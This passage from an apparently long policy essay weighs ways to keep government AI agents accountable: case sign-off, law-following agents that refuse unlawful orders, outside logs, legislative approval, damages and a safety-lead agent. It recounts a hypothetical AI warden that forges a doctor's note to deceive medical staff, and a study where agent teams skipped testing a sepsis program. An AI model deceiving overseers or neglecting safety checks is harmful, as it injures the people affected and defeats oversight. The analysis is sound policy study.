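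Critics have nevertheless used the symbol against the government. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. The investigation of the agency does not prove this accusation, but the publicity around Diella did spread news of the scandal abroad. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color and Pérez, who writes for a Uruguayan newspaper, would normally have little reason to cover an investigation of Albania's information technology agency.

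Albania shows that the model above starts too late, because Rama got worldwide attention for announcing Diella before the software had succeeded or failed at awarding anything. He also took more credit than the evidence supports when he claimed that uncompetitive contracts had fallen. Most of that fall must have come before Diella existed, and a tender that officials rig for a favoured company still counts as competitive if other companies bid. Albania does not show a leader escaping blame for an agent's bad decision, because no such decision has come to light.

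## Which arrangements would give the public someone who must answer?

Albania's decree on Diella made the prime minister responsible for the software, but it gave nobody outside his party a new way to find out what he had asked it to do or to penalise him for it. Human subordinates provide some of these checks without anyone planning it, because they can refuse orders, leave records, disclose wrongdoing, testify and be punished. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed substitutes for all five, but most proposals restore only one or two.

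### Approving every case

Human sign-off has an official review each file again, but it is only a partial solution. At ten minutes a file, the forty officials needed to review the benefits cases in a month would each review 1,000 decisions to stop benefits, of which about 30 would be wrong. An official who caught half of those errors would work 11 hours for each person spared a wrongful stop. That may be worth it, but a manager who wanted faster results could cut the time to one minute a file, and the signatures would not show the change.

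Even with ten minutes, officials might not catch half the mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that most research contradicts the policies' central assumption that people can do this reliably. Reviewers tend to defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it, and neither training nor instructions to double-check eliminate this tendency. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. Some American judges made the opposite error, detaining defendants whose risk scores supported release. In an exception Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their scoring tool's errors.

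Later research broadly supports him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If caseworkers make mistakes in 5% of cases and the agent in 3%, adding a reviewer might increase the errors, unless the reviewer has information that the agent lacks, such as who is in hospital. These experiments measured accuracy, and an agency might reasonably accept slightly more errors in return for officials who can explain them.

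Sign-off also assumes that managers know where their staff use AI. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports 2025 interviews with 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. They described council staff secretly putting case notes into ChatGPT, and gaps in human accountability were among the five main challenges they raised. An official who pastes in a file and signs the answer appears in the records as the person who made the decision.

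#### When the reviewer takes the blame

Green's second criticism is that sign-off rules reassure the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use, and shift responsibility from the agency's leaders, who chose and designed the system, to front-line staff with little power over it.

These staff can become the "moral crumple zones" that Schmitz and Bryson warn against. Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* after studying accidents with automated systems and how the press covered them. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

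In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The company had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault and could have braked, but others had designed the system, which relied on one bored person to catch its mistakes.

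An official with 1,000 files to approve in a month would be in a similar position. If the woman in hospital complained, the minister could point to the official's signature and apologise for the official's carelessness. Sign-off would then restore punishment, but the official would be the wrong person to punish.

#### Signing the rule instead of the case

The agency could keep an official involved without creating a crumple zone by requiring the agent to submit its criteria for the official's signature before applying them. An official who spent an hour reading the criteria might strike out the rule that silence proves ineligibility, which could prevent more harm than 40,000 hurried signatures.

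In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the human decision should come earlier. He calls reliance on final review the "oversight fallacy", because many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as designed, and the reviewer sees only the effects of other people's choices. He would set limits before deployment on what an agent may optimise, which data it may use, when it must hand a case to a person and when it must stop. Legislatures would set the basic limits, agencies would adapt them to each use, and suppliers would have to show that their systems obeyed them before winning a contract. Santoro supports his argument with the example of an invented city rather than with data.

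An official who must approve the criteria can refuse them, and can later testify about why silence counted as proof, because they will have considered the question. But an agent can apply a sensible rule badly or depart from it halfway through, so someone would still have to check a sample of files.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Another approach is to build refusal into the agent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in government should refuse to break the law even when the officials they serve tell them to. They call an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its superior into too much trouble.

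To refuse an unlawful order, an agent has to find the relevant law, interpret it, and stop if its planned action would break that law. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can already reason about statutes and judgments with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate the law into code. Before using an agent in a sensitive role, a government would test how well it followed the law and require a minimum score. Courts could also set aside the acts of agents that had not met this requirement.

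They concede that developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will follow any set of rules. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, several of the same scholars (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

Some harmful acts would also pass the test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that an act may be harmless when a person does it but damaging at an AI system's speed and scale. A caseworker who occasionally treats an unanswered letter as suspicious may be acting lawfully, and an agent could do the same to thousands of people in an afternoon without breaking any statute.

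#### Who decides what is lawful?

An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule, if it ignores the chance of a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. But many legal questions about the executive never reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

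The US president, usually acting through Justice Department lawyers, can also adopt legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. An agent that always accepted those interpretations would refuse very little that the White House wanted. If it sometimes rejected them, software would be overruling an elected president on a point of law, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require that. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

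#### Does this give power to developers?

The company that trains a model strongly influences what the model refuses to do, so an agent that could block a minister might in effect give the company a veto. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law is a more legitimate constraint than a company's own values, because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about it. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images more varied.

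Their reply is convincing for clear prohibitions, such as one on fabricating evidence. For disputed questions, much depends on who writes the test an agent must pass. A ministry could write one that any obedient agent would pass, and a company could write one that reflected its own politics. A body outside both, such as the national auditor, would be better, though it too would need a court to settle disagreements.

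Even a reliable refusal by an AI agent would constrain a minister less than an agency head's refusal, which the minister cannot get around without drawing attention. If the AI refuses, an aide can reword the order or try another model without anyone else knowing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal for law-following AI borrows from the law of agency, in which human agents have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable for breaking it. Software can follow that duty but cannot be held accountable for a breach. Law-following agents therefore need a way to make their refusals known.

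### Reports to legislatures and obedience to courts

In their 2026 research agenda on AI in the US executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether agents could automatically report abuses to Congress, send live updates to particular committees, or comply with subpoenas and court orders. They leave these questions open and do not work out a design.

Automatic reports would restore some disclosure. An agency's agent could notify a committee whenever it refused an order as unlawful or stopped far more payments than the agency had forecast. In the benefits example, legislators would learn the same day that the agent had stopped 40,000 payments, not the 15,000 forecast, before most claimants had opened their letters.

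False alarms could make such reports useless. If the agent flagged 1% of its cases as doubtful, the committee would receive 400 reports from one programme, many containing medical details. Reporting totals and refusals instead of individual cases would reduce the volume and the risk to privacy. Somebody must also decide in advance what triggers a report, whereas a human whistleblower can recognise an abuse that nobody anticipated. An agent that considered the silence rule sensible would not report it. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether AI could help human whistleblowers by giving them an anonymous way to contact watchdogs. This would be a useful addition as long as some humans still know what is going on.

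If an AI agent automatically complied with every subpoena, the government would lose its right to contest some demands for documents. The agent could instead send a sealed copy to a court, which would keep the material safe from deletion while people settled any dispute over privilege.

Compliance with court orders matters most when an agent could finish all 40,000 stops before an official reads the order. The agency could connect the agent to a verified court channel so that an order halts it immediately. Because a court can act only after somebody complains, the agency would also need a delay, perhaps 14 days, between telling people about a stop and carrying it out. Such a delay would be tolerable for benefits, but not for blocking a cyberattack.

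### Keeping the log outside the executive

A log is poor evidence if the agency can delete or rewrite it. The simplest protection is to send a copy of each entry, as the agent creates it, to a court, the national archive or an auditor who reports to the legislature. A cheaper option is to send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's text. If anyone later changed the text, it would no longer match the fingerprint, but recovering a deleted entry would require a full copy.

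An outside copy would improve the record more than any other proposal here. It would also improve testimony, because an official who knows that investigators have the log has less reason to lie about it. It would add almost no delay, but it would put the personal details of 40,000 people in a second place, where hackers or curious staff might find them. The agency could encrypt the copy and leave the key with a court, so the custodian could store the log but not read it.

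The custodian has to be independent in practice. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI with technical staff and clearance to examine secret systems, but warns that the agencies it oversees could capture it. Presidents can also remove such officials, as Donald Trump did when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening in January 2025. An auditor whom the legislature appoints and pays would be harder to remove, though a legislature that supports the leader might choose a timid one.

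Custody preserves only what the agency records, so it would not help with anything the minister said by telephone.

### Approval before deployment

Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any proposed human check works. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm without review and approval by a democratic body. If nobody trusts the algorithm without frequent human corrections, he would have the agency improve or abandon it.

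For the benefits agent, an official would have to sign a statement that the agent is fair to people who cannot reply, and attach the tests. This would create a record and a witness before any harm occurred. A committee could later ask the official why the statement was wrong, and punish the official for misleading the committee. Staff could also object during the approval process, while the minister still needs their help.

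Rozenshtein considers requiring Congress to authorise high-capability AI systems before the executive uses them, but sees serious obstacles. A president could veto the requirement, interpret it narrowly or use secrecy rules to hide a system. Legislators may also know too little to judge a test report, so Rozenshtein would restore the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised Congress until 1995. Expertise would not make a loyal majority oppose its own leader, but a public hearing would give the opposition and the press a record of the agency's promises.

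Approval can also go out of date, because suppliers update models and agencies rewrite instructions. Legislators could not vote on every change, but they could approve a specific task, such as checking income against tax records, and require a new vote when the agency gives the agent a new power. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress should approve individual systems for particular functions.

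### A right to damages from the state

Replacing an official with an AI agent can deprive a victim of a legal claim. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American state prisoner who will lose his sight without a daily medicine. To punish him for being rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note and withholds the drug. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it because it is not a "person", so there is no liability for the state to cover. The agent deceived the medical staff, so they are not liable either, and the state itself may be immune.

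They suggest that Congress could create a separate right to sue the federal government for harm caused by AI agents that do not follow the law, and remove the immunities that block similar claims about human officials. Since taxpayers would pay, the new right might not make the agency more careful. If each of the 1,200 wrongful stops cost the claimant $1,000, full compensation would total $1.2 million. If each of the 38,800 correct stops saved the agency $1,000, it would save $38.8 million and might consider the errors a minor expense. A fixed additional payment for each wrongful stop, charged to the agency's own budget, would make careless use more expensive.

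The better argument for a right to damages is that lawsuits produce evidence, as the one over the humanities grants did. A claimant can demand the agent's log and question whoever approved the agent, without waiting for a committee that the minister's party controls.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Agencies may divide a task among several AI agents, so that one writes the criteria, others read files and another answers objections. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that neglect can arise in such teams much as it does in offices.

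In one experiment, teams of a project-manager agent and eight coding agents each built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but the program could not meet both. The researchers compared the teams' programs with ones built by a single agent. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations.

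The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 35 or 36 with two versions of Opus, but only 1 to 5 points with the two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sick patients or try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the overall gap.

Telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. But appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety document increased the gain to about 32 points. Because the two goals conflicted, these gains came with higher treatment costs.

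The results were less clear in a second task, building a news recommender, where neglect explained less of the gap and the lead alone did not help consistently. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no models from other companies, and none of their tasks involved deciding real people's claims.

A benefits agency could still appoint a lead agent to look for claimants who cannot reply, with the power to put their cases on hold. This could prevent harm and would give investigators an obvious place to start reading the log. But the lead is also software, so a committee could not summon it, and dismissing it would punish nobody. The agency would still have to name an official for the lead to alert, and that official would have to answer for ignoring the alert.

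### Two worked designs

The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, and a group of Australian lawyers and engineers have each combined several of these ideas in one design.

The Urban Institute's playbook, by Cressman, is for people who build agents for non-experts to use in state and local government. Besides an audit trail, its principles call for a clear purpose with a measure of success, human oversight and ownership, and steps to reduce known risks. Small teams may be unable to meet every goal, and the playbook recommends that they then write down what they have not done and why, and plan to fix it.

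Such a note could be valuable evidence. If the builders of the benefits agent had written "not tested on people in hospital; no time before launch", a committee could ask who read it and who set the launch date. But the playbook is voluntary, and builders who expect these questions may prefer to write nothing. A legislature could therefore make the note a condition of approval.

The Australian proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), relies on technical enforcement. Blycha and colleagues would require every AI system to appear in a register that links it to an identified legal person. The agent would carry legal terms in a form that software can apply, and a separate check would compare each action with those terms and the law in force at the time. Withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

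AULA could block the stop that harmed the woman in hospital if the terms required a telephone call before any stop for an unanswered letter. It would also show whose authority the agent was using. But whoever drafts the terms must think to require the call. The registered legal person could also be a whole department, so people could sue it, but a committee still wouldn't know which person to question. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the system among AULA's limits, and testing it in practice among the open questions.

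### Which combination covers all five functions?

The table shows what each arrangement would restore if it worked as intended.

| Arrangement | Refusal | Record | Disclosure | Testimony | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every case | Yes, given enough time | Yes | Yes | Thin | Often of the wrong person |
| Sign-off on the criteria | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Law-following agents | For clear illegality | Some | No | No | No |
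| Automatic reports | No | Some | For planned triggers | No | No |
| Log held outside | No | Yes | Only if someone looks | Helps questioners | No |
| Approval before deployment | Before launch | Yes | Some | Yes | For misleading legislators |
| Damages from the state | No | Through lawsuits | Through lawsuits | Through lawsuits | The state pays |
| A safety-lead agent | Some | Some | No | No | No |

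Only arrangements that leave a person with a real decision to make give the public back someone who can both testify and be punished. Some rules, such as Canada's guidance and Australian defence policy, already name an accountable official. To be a useful witness, that official must also approve the agent's criteria, see its test results and have the power to stop it.

In a workable combination, the legislature would approve the task and require the responsible official to appear when summoned. An auditor outside the executive would hold the log and automatically receive reports of the agent's refusals and any unusual totals. Claimants could sue the state, and the official could lose their job for approving a bad rule or ignoring a warning. Automatic reports cannot show what a minister said in a meeting, so several other staff would also see the goal and the tests, and the law would protect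 them if they spoke out. Law-following agents would be a useful extra safeguard, but the combination would not depend on them.

In the benefits example, suppose the official and colleagues spend 16 hours on the criteria and test results, in addition to the 67 hours spent checking 400 random files. If a tenth of the claimants object and a person spends ten minutes on each objection, that adds about 667 hours. The total is 750 hours, roughly a ninth of the 6,700 hours needed to review every case. That is a month's work for four or five people instead of forty.

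The delays would be longer than the workload alone would require. Approval might take months the first time, and each batch of benefit stops would wait 14 days after the letters went out. That wait would cost the agency about two weeks of payments to people who no longer qualify, but it would give people who still qualify a chance to reply. A government could allow emergency exceptions that expire after 30 days unless the legislature renews them.
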